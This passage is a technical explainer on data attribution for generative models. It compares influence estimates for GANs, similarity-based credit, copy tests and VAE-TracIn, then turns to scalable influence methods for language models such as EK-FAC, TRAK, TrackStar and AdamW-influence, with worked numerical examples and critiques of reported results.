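For a discriminator that rates $x$ as $\psi x$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $\psi$, so a penalty on the squared gradient subtracts a multiple of $\psi^2$ from $V$ without directly affecting the generator. If we subtract $\psi^2/2$ in the small GAN, training with a step size of 0.1 converges to $\varphi = 3$ with the 6 in the training data and to $\varphi = 1.5$ without it. The equilibrium estimator predicts that removing the 6 changes $\varphi$ by −1.5, which now matches the result of retraining.

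This GAN does not meet Terashita and colleagues' stability condition, because $V$ has no upward curvature in $\varphi$. Their condition is sufficient for the estimator to work, but not necessary. For the sum to converge, every eigenvalue of $I-\eta J$ must have an absolute value below 1, and the gradient penalty achieves that here through the discriminator alone.

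## How well influence estimates for GANs work, and what replaces them

The error bounds are worst cases, so only a comparison with retraining can show how accurate the estimates are for a real network. Terashita and colleagues did this in 2021 with two small GANs. One learned to generate points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The other, an early type of convolutional GAN called a DCGAN, learned to generate handwritten digits like those in the MNIST dataset. Each trained on 10,000 instances for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

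The researchers removed 200 randomly chosen training instances one at a time, reran the training each time, and compared the actual change in a quality score with the estimated change. For the digits, they used the Inception score and the FID, computed with a classifier trained on digits. For the points, they used the average log-likelihood of real points under a smooth density fitted to the generated points.

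Two measures summarise how well the estimated ranking of instances agrees with the ranking from retraining. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for a random one. The Jaccard index takes the ten highest and ten lowest instances from each ranking, then divides the number that appear in both sets of 20 by the number that appear in at least one. Two random sets of 20 out of 200 would score about 0.05.

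Terashita and colleagues traced influence back over the last 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 epochs and retrained over the same epochs. The estimates did significantly better than a random ranking in every case except the Jaccard index for the Inception score over all 50 epochs, but they became less accurate over more epochs because the errors of the linear approximation accumulate from step to step.

The most accurate estimates trace back one epoch, so they measure only the effect of the GAN seeing an image 49 times instead of 50.

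### Accuracy over a whole training run

In 2025, Terashita and colleagues varied the length of the training run itself and traced influence back to the start. They began with a four-parameter linear-quadratic GAN. Its generator multiplies the noise by one number and adds another, and its discriminator rates a number $x$ as $\psi_1x^2+\psi_2x$. This GAN meets the stability condition, and following the training steps (ITD) gave a tau of 1.00 for every run length from 2 to 10,000 steps. Differentiating the equilibrium (AID) with 10,000 terms gave a tau of only 0.25 after 50 steps but 1.00 after 10,000, as the theory predicts.

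The DCGAN has no such guarantee. It trained on 10,000 digits in batches of 100, so 100 steps make one epoch. The table gives the average tau for the influence of 100 images on the Inception score. The average excludes the two repetitions, out of ten, where training did not converge.

| Training steps | Following the steps (ITD) | Differentiating the equilibrium (AID, 1,000 terms) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
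| 200 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

A tau of 0.94 means that the estimates put 97% of pairs in the right order. A tau of 0.14 means they get 57% right, while guessing would get 50%. The high values come from GANs that had barely started training. For a run of 100 epochs, you can learn little from the estimates about which of two images mattered more.

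The likely cause of the decline is the instability of GAN training, which can make small differences grow from step to step, as in the small GAN without squared terms. Differences in random seeds don't explain it, because the retrained runs kept the same starting parameters and batches.

### Removing harmful images in bulk

Both papers also tested whether the scores are useful for cleaning a dataset. In 2021, Terashita and colleagues trained GANs on 50,000 instances, removed those with the most harmful scores, and measured quality on new data. To keep the estimates reliable and limit computation, they traced back and reran only the last epoch.

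The table shows the average changes from removing half of the digits, over 15 repetitions. A lower FID and a higher Inception score are better. The isolation forest is a standard anomaly detector, which flags instances that are easy to separate from the rest.

| How they chose the 25,000 images | Change in FID | Change in Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on FID | −0.38 | +0.10 |
| Influence on Inception score | −0.36 | +0.14 |
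| Influence on the discriminator's loss | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| Isolation forest | +1.09 | −0.23 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Selecting by one score also improved the other, so the method did more than exploit the quirks of a single metric. But the gains varied a lot between runs. In five runs that Terashita and colleagues show in detail, the change in FID ranged from −0.85 to +0.09.

The images the method flagged as harmful had nothing visibly wrong with them. In one run, the generator produced too many 1s and no 6s, and the method flagged many 1s as harmful and many 6s as helpful. In another run, it flagged 7s as harmful but not 4s. The pattern was clearest in the runs that improved most. With the two-dimensional points, the harmful instances lay in the regions where the generator produced too many points.

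An image is therefore harmful only in relation to a particular trained generator. A clearly written 1 is harmful to a generator that already draws too many 1s, but might help another. After removing the harmful images, Terashita and colleagues found that some latent variables that had produced a 1 now produced other digits, so the output became more varied. They did not see the digits become sharper.

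### The discriminator's loss as a rival query

Terashita and colleagues had included the discriminator's loss to show that a GAN's loss is a poor query. To their surprise, selecting data by this loss improved all three quality scores, although less than their own method did. For the two-dimensional points, its best gain was about four-fifths of their method's. They concluded that the discriminator's loss weakly measures the quality of the generator trained alongside it.

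Their 2025 paper reports that this baseline failed, apart from small improvements in FID, but the results are more mixed. In a test with the linear-quadratic GAN, about 5% of the 1,000 training numbers were planted in a cluster around −2, while the rest centred on 1. Selecting by the discriminator's loss achieved about two-thirds of the best gain from influence on the log-likelihood. However, the planted numbers were easy to find, and the isolation forest did as well as influence.

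On MNIST, removing the 30% of images with the worst influence on the discriminator's loss and retraining from the start lowered the FID by 0.33. Selecting images by their influence on the FID itself lowered it by 0.40. Selecting by influence on the loss was close to useless for the Inception score. These results support using a quality score as the query, but they don't show that the loss contains no information about quality.

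### Why weak scores can still clean a dataset

Retraining the digit GAN from the start took 10,000 steps, and at that length tau had fallen to 0.14. Removing 30% of the images, chosen by their influence scores, still raised the Inception score by 0.09. Retraining only the last epoch, with influence scores from that epoch alone, raised it by a similar amount, 0.10.

These results are compatible because cleaning needs much less precision than ranking individual images. If scores and true effects are normally distributed and agree with a tau of 0.14 (a correlation of about 0.22), the worst-scoring 30% of images are, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation more harmful than the average image. That is tiny for one image, but over 15,000 images it adds up to about 3,800 standard deviations, assuming the effects add. A successful cleaning test is therefore weak evidence that any particular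 image's score is right.

Part of the gain may not depend on which images are removed. When Terashita and colleagues removed random images and retrained from the start, the Inception score rose by up to 0.05. They suggest that removing images scales down the gradient, much like lowering the learning rate. This follows from their definition of removal, which keeps the divisor at $n$. Removing images chosen by following the steps still produced significantly larger gains than removing random ones.

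The equilibrium estimator did badly here. Removing 30% of the digits, chosen by their estimated influence on the FID, raised the FID by 2.48 after full retraining.

### Cat faces

The largest model in these tests is StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces. Terashita and colleagues took a version trained on human faces and fine-tuned it on 3,336 photographs of cats. Using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they trained only a small set of added parameters and computed influence with respect to those. The scores therefore cover the cat photographs but not the human faces from the original training.

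The accuracy test excluded StyleGAN because computing the true influence would have required too much retraining. StyleGAN was evaluated only with the cleaning test, which was run once.

For each selection method, they kept the model with the best FID on validation data. They then measured density, which reflects the quality of the pictures, and coverage, which reflects their variety.

| How they chose the images to remove | Density | Coverage |
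|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.738 | 0.696 |
| Influence on FID, following the steps | 0.778 | 0.717 |
| Influence on FID, differentiating the equilibrium | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Isolation forest | 0.790 | 0.693 |
| Random | 0.772 | 0.691 |

Even random removal raised density, so the density results are little evidence about the scores. The increase in coverage from following the steps is more interesting, because removing data would normally reduce variety. The images are consistent with this increase. The most harmful ones were mostly of yellow striped cats, which are common in the dataset, while many of the helpful ones showed cats without stripes or with dark faces and ears. After the removal, some latent variables that had produced striped cats produced unstriped ones. However, there was only one run, so it is unclear how much of the 0.021 increase is due to chance.

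Both papers measure effects on the overall quality of a generator's output. Neither tests whether a particular training image contributed to a particular generated picture, which is what an artist might want to know about her painting. They do show how pictures generated from fixed latent variables change after many training images are removed at once, but if a digit changes when half the dataset is removed, that doesn't identify which of the removed images caused the change.

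### Matching pictures by similarity

A simpler approach ignores the training process and looks for training images that resemble the output. *GMValuator* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses this resemblance to score training images. The method needs only the training images and a set of generated ones, so it works for any image generator.

1. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, turns every picture into a vector. The software compresses the vectors and quickly finds the $k$ training images closest to each generated picture.
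2. A slower measure of perceptual similarity, LPIPS or DreamSim, computes the distance $d_{ij}$ between each of these training images $x_i$ and the generated picture $\hat x_j$.
3. Each generated picture distributes credit among its $k$ matches in proportion to $\exp(-d_{ij})$, with less credit to distribute if its quality is low.
4. The value of a training image is the sum of the credit it receives from all generated pictures.

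Before the adjustment for quality, the credit is

$$\mathcal V(x_i,\hat x_j)=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\exp(-d_{lj})}.$$

To support the idea, Yang and colleagues split the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 into two subsets and trained BigGAN, a larger GAN, on one of them. In a two-dimensional map of image features, the generated aeroplanes overlapped more with the training subset than with the other. But the researchers seem to have chosen subsets that did not overlap on such a map, which makes the result easy to get. It shows that a GAN imitates its training set, but not whether the closest image in that set mattered more than the rest.

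The small GAN from the previous section shows how far similarity and influence can diverge. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, it outputs 2.4. If all four numbers are candidates and similarity is measured by plain distance, the credit compares with the leave-one-out effects as follows.

| Training number | Distance from the output | Share of credit | Effect of removal on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 17% | −0.20 |
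| 2 | 0.4 | 45% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 37% | −0.60 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2% | −1.20 |

A similarity score gives the 6 almost no credit, although removing it changes the output most. The 6 is far from the output but still raises it, and the score measures only closeness.

The scores also can't show that nothing matches, because the shares stay the same if every distance grows by the same amount. Two candidates at distances 0.1 and 0.6 get 62% and 38% of the credit, and so do two candidates at 5.1 and 5.6. A near copy of a training image can therefore get the same scores as a picture unlike anything in the training set.

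The method also never assigns negative credit, so it cannot identify harmful images. It would probably give high credit to the 1s in a GAN that draws too many 1s, because many generated pictures would match them. Influence on the FID led to the opposite judgement. Yang and colleagues object that the 2021 influence method depends on the choice of quality metric. That is true in principle, but selections by FID and Inception score had similar effects in practice. Their own method depends instead on the choice of similarity measure.

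Their theoretical argument uses yet another definition, in which the real contributors to a set of generated pictures are the $K$ training images from which an ideal generator would produce the most similar set. This definition identifies images that would be enough to produce the output, whereas leave-one-out identifies images whose removal would change it. The software uses a simpler method than either. It finds the training images that look most like the output, which is useful for deciding where a person should look first.

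### Testing for copies

Every picture has a nearest neighbour in the training set, so finding one is not evidence of copying. A test for copying needs a baseline, such as real images that the GAN never saw. If the generator has learned the general distribution, its pictures should be about as far from their nearest training images as these held-out images are from theirs. If the generated pictures are systematically closer, the generator is probably copying.

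For example, suppose a generator trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6 outputs 1.1, 2.1 and 2.9, each 0.1 away from the nearest training number. Three held-out numbers, 2.5, 4 and 5, are 0.5, 1 and 1 away from the nearest training number. If we pair every output with every held-out number, the output is closer to the training data in all nine pairs. If the generator were not copying, we would expect this in about half of them.

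Such a test measures the generator as a whole and can miss rare copies. If 1% of the outputs are exact copies and the rest behave normally, the expected share of pairs rises only from 50% to 50.5%. Finding copies of particular works also requires inspecting the closest pairs, preferably using several distance measures, because a mirrored or cropped copy can differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel.

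One can also start from a training image and adjust the latent variable until the generator's output matches the image as closely as possible, then do the same for held-out images. If the generator can reproduce the training images almost perfectly but not the held-out ones, it has memorised the training images. This search can find a copy that random sampling would rarely produce, but it may get stuck before it finds the right latent variable.

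A close copy of a training image is good evidence that the generator learned from that image or from another version of it. But an image can also shape the colours or poses of thousands of generated pictures without any of them being a copy, so the absence of a copy doesn't show that the image had no influence.

### Using a model whose loss contains the image

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) also turn random noise into pictures, but they train without a discriminator. An encoder maps each training image $x$ to a distribution $q(u\mid x)$ over latent variables, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample $u$. The loss for one image is

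$$L(x,\theta)=-\mathbb E_{u\sim q(u\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid u)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(u\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(u)\right).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps the latent variables close to the distribution $p(u)$ from which the model later draws its noise. Each training image has its own loss, which depends directly on the decoder, the network that makes the pictures. The gradient products that are always zero for a GAN's generator can therefore be used to estimate influence here.

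Kong and Chaudhuri's VAE-TracIn (2021) applies TracIn to VAEs, using the loss on a generated picture as the query. Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to find the training images that contributed most to that picture.

A VAE that ignores its latent variable and always outputs $\theta$ reduces to the earlier example of fitting a mean, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-x)^2$ apart from a constant. Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, it learns to output 3. At a checkpoint where $\theta$ was still 2, the gradient of the loss on this output is $-1$. The gradients for the four training numbers are 1, 0, $-1$ and $-4$, so their scores are $-1$, 0, 1 and 4. The 6 ranks first because it moved $\theta$ most strongly towards the final output, while a similarity search would rank the 3 first. At the final checkpoint, the gradient for the output is zero, so every score is also zero.

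TracIn, as Garima and colleagues defined it, doesn't use the Hessian, so Yang and colleagues' objection that VAE-TracIn requires computationally intensive Hessian estimates seems misplaced. Their other objection, that the method doesn't extend easily to other generative models, is correct for GANs.

The score measures which training images lowered the VAE's loss on the generated picture. The loss is an upper bound on the picture's negative log-probability, so these are roughly the images that made the picture more probable. But the loss also depends on the encoder, which the VAE doesn't use when it generates a picture from noise. A training image can therefore score highly partly because it trained the encoder to recognise such pictures. Restricting the gradients to the decoder's parameters would remove the encoder's direct share of the score.

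## Estimating influence in language models

The influence function applies directly to a GPT-style model, without a detour through a second network. The difficulty is size. Up to a constant factor, the score of a training sequence $z$ for a query $f$ is

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For a model with one billion parameters, each gradient is a list of one billion numbers, and the Hessian has a billion rows and a billion columns. At two bytes a number, the gradients of one million training sequences take up

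$$10^6\times 10^9\times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2\ \text{petabytes},$$

and the Hessian takes up a thousand times as much. If the software compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers, the same million sequences need only 8.2 gigabytes.

The training gradients don't have to be stored. One can multiply the query's gradient by $H^{-1}$ to get a single vector, then compute each training gradient in turn, take its dot product with that vector, and discard it. But as *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* points out, computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as the pretraining itself, and it has to be repeated for each new query.

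### A Hessian that software can invert

The older method, an iterative algorithm called LiSSA, computes $H^{-1}v$ for a vector $v$ by adding up a long series of terms, much like the equilibrium estimator for GANs. It often takes thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds an approximate Hessian once per model and can then invert it for any query with little computation.

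EK-FAC exploits the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one token, the gradient with respect to the weights is $s\,a^\top$, the matrix of products of each entry of $s$ with each entry of $a$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, but the 20,480 entries of $s$ and $a$ determine one token's gradient.

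The procedure has five steps:

1. Run text through the model. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own probabilities, and compute the gradients as if that token were the correct one. With labels drawn this way, the average product of gradients equals the Gauss–Newton Hessian.
2. For each layer, average $a\,a^\top$ over tokens to get a matrix $A$, and average $s\,s^\top$ to get a matrix $S$.
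3. Approximate the layer's part of the Hessian by the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, in which every entry is one entry of $A$ times one entry of $S$.
4. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$. Each pair of them defines a direction in the space of weights. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and use it as the curvature there.
5. Add the damping constant to each curvature, and divide the query's gradient by the result, direction by direction.

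The first three steps alone make up the older K-FAC method. For the example layer, the exact matrix would have $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. K-FAC needs to invert only these two, because

$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}\,\text{vec}(V) = \text{vec}\left(S^{-1}\,V A^{-1}\right),$$

where $V$ is the vector rearranged in the shape of the weight matrix.

Step 3 discards all interactions between layers and treats inputs and output gradients as independent. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input $a$ and output gradient $s$ are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2s^2$, which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets $2\times2=4$, so without damping its influence scores are twice as large as they should be. Step 4 removes this error by computing the average of $a^2s^2$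 directly. In a layer with many weights, it corrects the curvature along the chosen directions but doesn't change the directions.

Another complication is that a sequence's gradient is a sum over its positions. For 512 tokens, the average square of this sum is 512 times that of one token's contribution if the contributions are independent with mean zero, and $512^2$ times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, but then used the gradients of whole sequences in step 4.

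They applied all of this only to the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each token's vector separately and hold most of the parameters. The scores therefore exclude anything the model learned by changing its attention weights or embeddings. On the 810-million-parameter model, the estimates matched the proximal Bregman objective about as well as LiSSA's, and better than gradient products without a Hessian.

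### Reducing the number of gradients

EK-FAC solves the Hessian problem but still needs a gradient for each training sequence. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

The first was to score only the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query, according to a variant of BM25. This discards most of the corpus before the influence calculation starts, including texts that are related to the query in meaning but use different words.

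The second approach was to process many queries in one pass over the corpus. Each training gradient is then used for every query, but the software must keep all the query vectors in memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed each layer's part of the vector to a matrix of rank 32. This reduced the example layer's part from 67 million numbers to 655,360 and hardly changed the scores. Hundreds of queries can then fit in memory, but any query that arrives after the pass requires another pass.

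They scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences for most of their experiments, still only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

### What the scans found in 2023

These results are dated in that the models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, were already much smaller than the leading ones of the time. The results are still the usual starting point for claims about what influence functions reveal.

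The clearest pattern was that as models grew, the most influential texts shifted from those sharing the query's words to those related to it in meaning. For a joke answer naming Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the smallest model's 50 most influential sequences all contained words from the answer, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's were political satire, fake news and parodies. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, the example shown for the small model was a legal dispute over the clips on a lift cable, and the one for the large model was a passage that counts and averages friendships. The difference was smaller for simple facts, since even the smallest model's influential sequences often contained the answer.

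In larger models, training text in one language also had more influence on queries in another. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

A training document can state a fact correctly and still have almost no influence on the model's statement of it if the document puts the phrases in a different order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential sequences mentioned the office before the name. When Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sequences with the name first, the influence fell to nearly zero. The training objective makes this plausible, because a page that says "George Washington was the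 first President" trains the model to predict the office from the name, whereas the query requires predicting the name from the office.

The influence was spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by $e$, or about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means that it would raise the probability by about 10%. In the largest model, none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

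Exact copies could score low too. For famous quotations, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly the same passage as the query. The top sequence for a passage from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top sequence for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009. One would expect a low score for a line with so many near-copies in the corpus.

On average, influence was spread evenly over the network's layers, but it was concentrated in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the middle layers for a query about the Consumer Price Index, the most influential sequence discussed other economic indicators without mentioning the index. Methods that use only the last layer, such as representer points, would miss such texts.

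Grosse and colleagues usually left sequences out of their displayed lists if the influence came from only a handful of tokens, because such sequences often seemed irrelevant. They did not know whether these sequences reflected errors in the algorithm or real influence. They applied the same filter to every model size, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between small and large models, but the unfiltered lists would look less convincing.

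Later work also suggests that the scans missed some relevant texts. Grosse and colleagues used the ordinary loss, and when Yu and colleagues tested EK-FAC with that loss, it missed many relevant documents.

### Compressing gradients with random projections

The alternative to repeating the pass over the corpus is to store a compressed version of every training gradient. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, does this with random numbers. It multiplies each gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows, which turns it into a short vector $\phi = Pg$. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ serves as the Hessian. With $k = 4{,}096$ it has only 16.8 million entries, so a computer can invert it exactly. The core of the score is

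$$\phi_{\text{query}}^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_z.$$

Projection works because it roughly preserves dot products. If the entries of $P$ are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/k$, the dot product of two projected vectors equals the original one on average. For two unrelated vectors of length 1, the typical error is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.016 when each projected vector has $k = 4{,}096$ entries.

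Even a small typical error matters in a search, because the highest scores include the largest errors. Among a million unrelated sequences, the largest chance similarity to the query would be about 0.075, so a sequence with a true similarity of 0.05 would be hard to find. With 65,536 numbers, the typical error falls to 0.004 and the largest of a million to about 0.02. Projection therefore loses weak similarities first, which is a drawback when influence is spread thinly over many texts.

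The random matrix is itself a burden. For the layer with 67 million weights, a projection to 4,096 numbers needs a matrix with 275 billion entries. LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection, avoids it by compressing the two parts of the gradient separately, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe. One small random matrix $P_a$ shortens the input $a_t$ at each token $t$ to 64 numbers, and another, $P_s$, does the same for the output gradient $s_t$. The compressed gradient is

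$$\sum_t (P_s s_t)(P_a a_t)^\top,$$

a table of 64 by 64, or 4,096 numbers. The two matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, and the software never builds the full gradient.

The saving comes with a different kind of noise. If two tokens produce the same input to the layer but have unrelated output gradients, the true dot product of their weight gradients is zero. Because only 64 numbers represent the output gradient, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, instead of 0.016. LoGra also keeps 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix rather than for the whole model. With 50 matrices, a million sequences take up 410 gigabytes instead of 8.2.

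### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied compressed gradients to an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient as follows:

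1. It adds up the loss gradients over the tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training optimiser had already estimated. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate the dot products.
3. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a two-sided projection like LoGra's. Garima and colleagues had already described this projection in their TracIn paper.
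4. It multiplies the result by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is a small Hessian like TRAK's.
5. It scales the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1.

In step 4, Chang and colleagues mix the training data's matrix with one computed from the test queries:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99. All of their queries followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Without the mixing, the same passages came up for many queries because they resembled the template. The mixing suppresses what the queries have in common. As a result, a passage's score for one query depends on which other queries are in the test set, and the method can't explain why the model handles the template well.

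Step 5 discards the gradients' magnitude. Suppose passage A's processed gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the query, while passage B's has length 1 and a similarity of 0.5. If the query's vector has length 1, the dot products are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so an influence function would rank A first, while TrackStar ranks B first. Ignoring magnitude keeps unusual passages with huge gradients from appearing in every list, but the score no longer estimates how much the output would change if the passage were removed from the training data, and the sum of several passages' scores has no clear meaning.

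At two bytes a number, the vectors for C4 take up about 48 terabytes. Once they exist, a new query needs only dot products.

Chang and colleagues compared methods on 5,415 factual queries. They checked whether each method's top passages contain the fact, and whether a single training step on a top passage raises the probability of the right answer, a test they call tail-patching. TrackStar was best at finding passages that raise the probability, but BM25, which doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that contain the fact.

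The passages that TrackStar ranked highest often did not contain the fact. Some reinforced the kind of answer that usually follows such a question, and others made a common name or place more likely. For example, a page can make "USA" a more probable answer to a question about a college without mentioning that college. Influential passages and passages that state the fact overlapped more in larger models and in models trained on more text. Yu and colleagues' removal tests later confirmed that the passages stating a fact are often not the most influential ones.

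TRAK's accuracy in the comparison also depended heavily on how many sentences it searched. Its mean reciprocal rank, where 1 means that a correct passage always comes first, was 0.401 when each query had only 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences in the test collection. Chang and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of scaling to length 1 and to TRAK's margin function, a form of the log-odds that it applies to a whole example. Changing the loss to log-odds helped in Yu and colleagues' tests, but there each token had its own log-odds.

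### Following the training run

All of the methods so far use the finished model. Unrolling instead uses the recorded training steps, as in the GAN estimator, with the Hessian in place of the Jacobian. If $g_z$ is the contribution of sequence $z$ to the update at step $t$, removing it from that step changes the query by about

$$\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\right] g_z,$$

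where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$, $H_s$ the Hessian on that step's batch, and later steps come first in the product. The bracket describes how the rest of training preserves, shrinks or enlarges the change. TracIn leaves it out. When a model fits a mean with a learning rate of 0.1, every later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so only 12% of it remains after 20 steps.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, the average of the gradient $g$ is $g$ and the root of the average square is $|g|$, so AdamW moves the parameter by $\eta\,g/|g|$, which has the same size whatever the gradient's size. Suppose the batch's gradient is 4 and one example contributes 3 of it. Under plain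 gradient descent, removing the example shrinks the step by three quarters. Under AdamW, removing it leaves the first step unchanged but alters the running averages, which affect later steps.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, correct for this by jointly tracking changes in the parameters, the average gradient and the average squared gradient. They call the result AdamW-influence. To test it, they removed individual examples from a single training step, continued the run and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlations for GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

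| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction roughly doubled most of the correlations, but the percentages Deng and colleagues report can make the improvement look larger than it is. Their largest relative gain, 500%, came from a small image network where the correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.09. The runs were also short. Llama trained for 64 updates, on 512 examples in batches of eight. At the two higher learning rates, the estimates still ranked the examples poorly.

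Deng and colleagues sort the errors into three groups. The first arises when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one used, the main example being the wrong optimiser. The second comes from approximating each update with a straight line. The third comes from rounding and from graphics processors adding numbers in varying orders, and it also affects retraining. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the straight-line approximation caused most of the error that remained after the correction for AdamW.

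The straight-line error grows with a higher learning rate, which increases the error at each step, and with a longer stretch between the instance's appearance and the end of training, which lets more errors add up. Near the end of the run, the estimates ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts which examples will have large errors without any retraining. On the digits, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors.

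They recommend choosing training data by estimating an example's effect only a few steps ahead instead of at the end of training. The best horizon on the digits was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. This advice helps little in explaining a finished model, because the model may have seen the document in question a million steps before training ended.

The method needs a lot of memory because it stores a $p \times 3p$ matrix for a model with $p$ parameters. Random projection does not help because it mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately. For the language models, Deng and colleagues tracked ten random subsets of the parameters and averaged the results. The correlations in the table therefore also reflect any error from using subsets instead of all the parameters.

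MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, treats the whole training run as one calculation and differentiates the query with respect to the weight of every training example, which avoids approximating the Hessian. Like the GAN estimator, it scores all examples in one backward pass. It uses the derivative of the actual update rule, so it has no optimiser mismatch. However, using this derivative to estimate the effect of removing an example entirely still assumes that the query changes linearly with the example's weight. The error analysis by Deng and colleagues does not cover MAGIC.

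A backward pass of this kind needs the state of training at every step. With AdamW, the state of a model with one billion parameters is three billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing it for 10,000 steps takes 120 terabytes. Software can instead save every hundredth state and recompute each stretch of 100 steps when needed, which reduces storage to about 2.4 terabytes and roughly doubles the forward computation. Recomputing only works if the run is exactly repeatable, with the same batches in the same order. Each new query requires another backward pass.

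### Optimising the model towards and away from its output

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* avoids computing gradients for the training sequences. It measures how training on the output affects the model's loss on each training sequence, rather than how training on each sequence affects the output. The method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then computes the loss on every training sequence under both copies and ranks the sequences by the absolute difference.

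For small steps, this gives the same product as an influence function. Let $\hat x$ be the generated text and $F$ an approximate Hessian. A step of size $\alpha$ away from the text moves the parameters by $\delta = \alpha F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat x,\theta)$, and a step towards it moves them by $-\delta$. The difference in loss on a training sequence $z$ is

$$L(z,\theta+\delta) - L(z,\theta-\delta) \approx 2\alpha\,\nabla L(z,\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\hat x,\theta).$$

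The second-order terms are equal for both copies and cancel, so the difference is more accurate than an estimate from one copy. $F$ is a diagonal matrix here, which makes it a much cruder approximation than EK-FAC because it discards all interactions between parameters.

In practice, ten steps go beyond this linear range. If they didn't, either copy alone would produce the same ranking as the pair. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the method's top three training sequences changed the probability of the generated text by 101% when the method used both copies. The change was 83% when it used only the copy trained away from the text, and 22% when it used only the copy trained towards the text.

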